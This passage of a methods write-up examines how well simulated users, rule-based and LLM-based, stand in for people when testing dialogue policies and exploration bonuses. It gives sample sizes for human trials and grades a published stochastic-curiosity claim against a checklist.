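For a bonus, this design gives four results, because the policies trained with and without the bonus are each tested with both users. If the bonus adds 10 points with the training user and 2 with the other, most of the gain is probably adaptation to one simulator. Changing a simulator setting, such as PyDial's "unfriendly" option, is a weaker check because the same rules still produce the replies.

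### How simulated results compare with people

Takanobu and colleagues had 100 crowd workers talk to each of five MultiWOZ systems that they had already tested in simulation.

| System | Success with the simulator, % | Success with people, % |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with a hand-written policy | 80.9 | 62 |
| Text-to-text model (DAMD) | 48.5 | 23 |
| Latent-action policy, separate language understanding | 47.7 | 23 |
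| Latent-action policy, learned belief tracker | 40.4 | 14 |
| Hand-written policy, learned belief tracker | 27.8 | 27 |

They conclude that simulation is a valid alternative early in development, because simulated and human results correlated moderately (0.46 to 0.72, depending on the system) and the same system came first in both. The order of the other four changed. The system that came last in simulation came second with people. Its 4-point lead over the next two is within the margin of error for 100 dialogues, but in simulation it had trailed them by about 20 points. Simulation identified the best system but was little help in ranking the rest, and most gains from a bonus are much smaller than 20 points.

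So the last step is a trial with people, and it needs to be large enough. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of d between two success rates near p, each policy needs roughly

16 p(1 − p) / d² dialogues.

Detecting a 10-point difference around 70 per cent takes about 340 dialogues per policy, and a 5-point difference around 90 per cent takes about 580. The 3-point difference in the trial by Kreyssig and colleagues would have taken well over 1,000. The FeudalGain trial had 400 dialogues per policy, which was ample for its 28-point gap, but it tested only one trained policy of each kind. Dividing the same number of dialogues among several trained policies would also account for variation between training runs.

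### Language models in the role of the user

Simulated users based on language models sound far more natural than rule-based ones, but they can still mislead. Zhou and colleagues scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched people, combining comparisons of style, information, clarification, reactions to errors, task outcomes and ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

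The separate scores are more useful than the index. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by difficulty and measured how far the agent's success with simulated users differed from its success with people. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the average gap was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between one group of people and another. But GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 on communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. A simulator can thus produce roughly the right success rate for one agent while behaving quite unlike a customer, and the rate may be wrong for an agent that asks different questions.

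Simulated users tend to give complete details at the start, whereas a real customer might only mention wanting to return something. A simulated user who gives every detail leaves the agent little to ask about, so testing information rewards this way would probably understate the value of learning to ask well.

*Lost in Simulation* found that changing the model that plays the user moved an agent's success rate on τ-bench retail tasks by up to 9 points. By comparison, the information reward of Kong and colleagues gained about 1 point over its best competitor on τ²-Bench. *Lost in Simulation* also found that testing with simulated users understated the agent's success on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an average over all users can hide a policy's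 poor performance for some of them.

In *UserProxyBench*, the simulated user broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of the successful conversations. Realism is a separate requirement, since a simulated user could follow every instruction and still not talk like a real customer.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people do only a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Researchers should report whether the agents' ranking in simulation stayed the same with people. To show whether a bonus helped, both stages should include the policy trained without it.

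### Grading a published claim

The table below lists the questions in the order of the test. Its last column applies them to Chien and Hsu's claim that stochastic curiosity with mutual information improves dialogue policies.

| Question | Stochastic curiosity |
|---|---|
| Did the baseline get as much tuning as the new method? | No sign of it. DQN used default settings. |
| Did both methods use the same number of dialogues, including pre-training? | Yes, 10,000 each, with no separate pre-training mentioned. |
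| Does the study report success and task reward without the bonus? | Yes, both. |
| Are there at least five training runs, with the spread between them? | Partly. Ten seeds, but no spread. |
| Does a comparison change only the bonus? | Partly. One version adds the bonus and keeps the random actions, but it leaves out mutual information. |
| Do the tests include tasks that need little exploration? | Yes, 18 tasks of varying difficulty. |
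| Does the gain survive with a different simulated user? | Not tested. |
| Does it survive with people? | Not tested. |

If the answer to one of the first questions is "no", the bonus may not have caused the gain at all. This is more serious than a "no" to the last question, which limits the claim to one simulator.

The published reward and success figures imply that dialogues averaged about 8.0 turns both with and without the full method, so the bonus did not raise success by making conversations longer. Because each of the 18 tasks needed its own training runs, comparing gains across tasks gives a rough check on whether they were due to luck. The full method's average gain of 5.5 points has a standard error of 0.7 across tasks, so a few good seeds are unlikely to explain it. Plain curiosity's gain of 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.8, is borderline.

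Consistent results across the 18 tasks don't rule out a poor baseline, because bad settings would hold DQN back in all of them. The claim therefore gets a middling grade, since the results are good evidence only that the method improves PyDial's default DQN with PyDial's simulated user. The easiest way to raise the grade would be to rerun the 18 tasks with a tuned DQN and with noisy networks.
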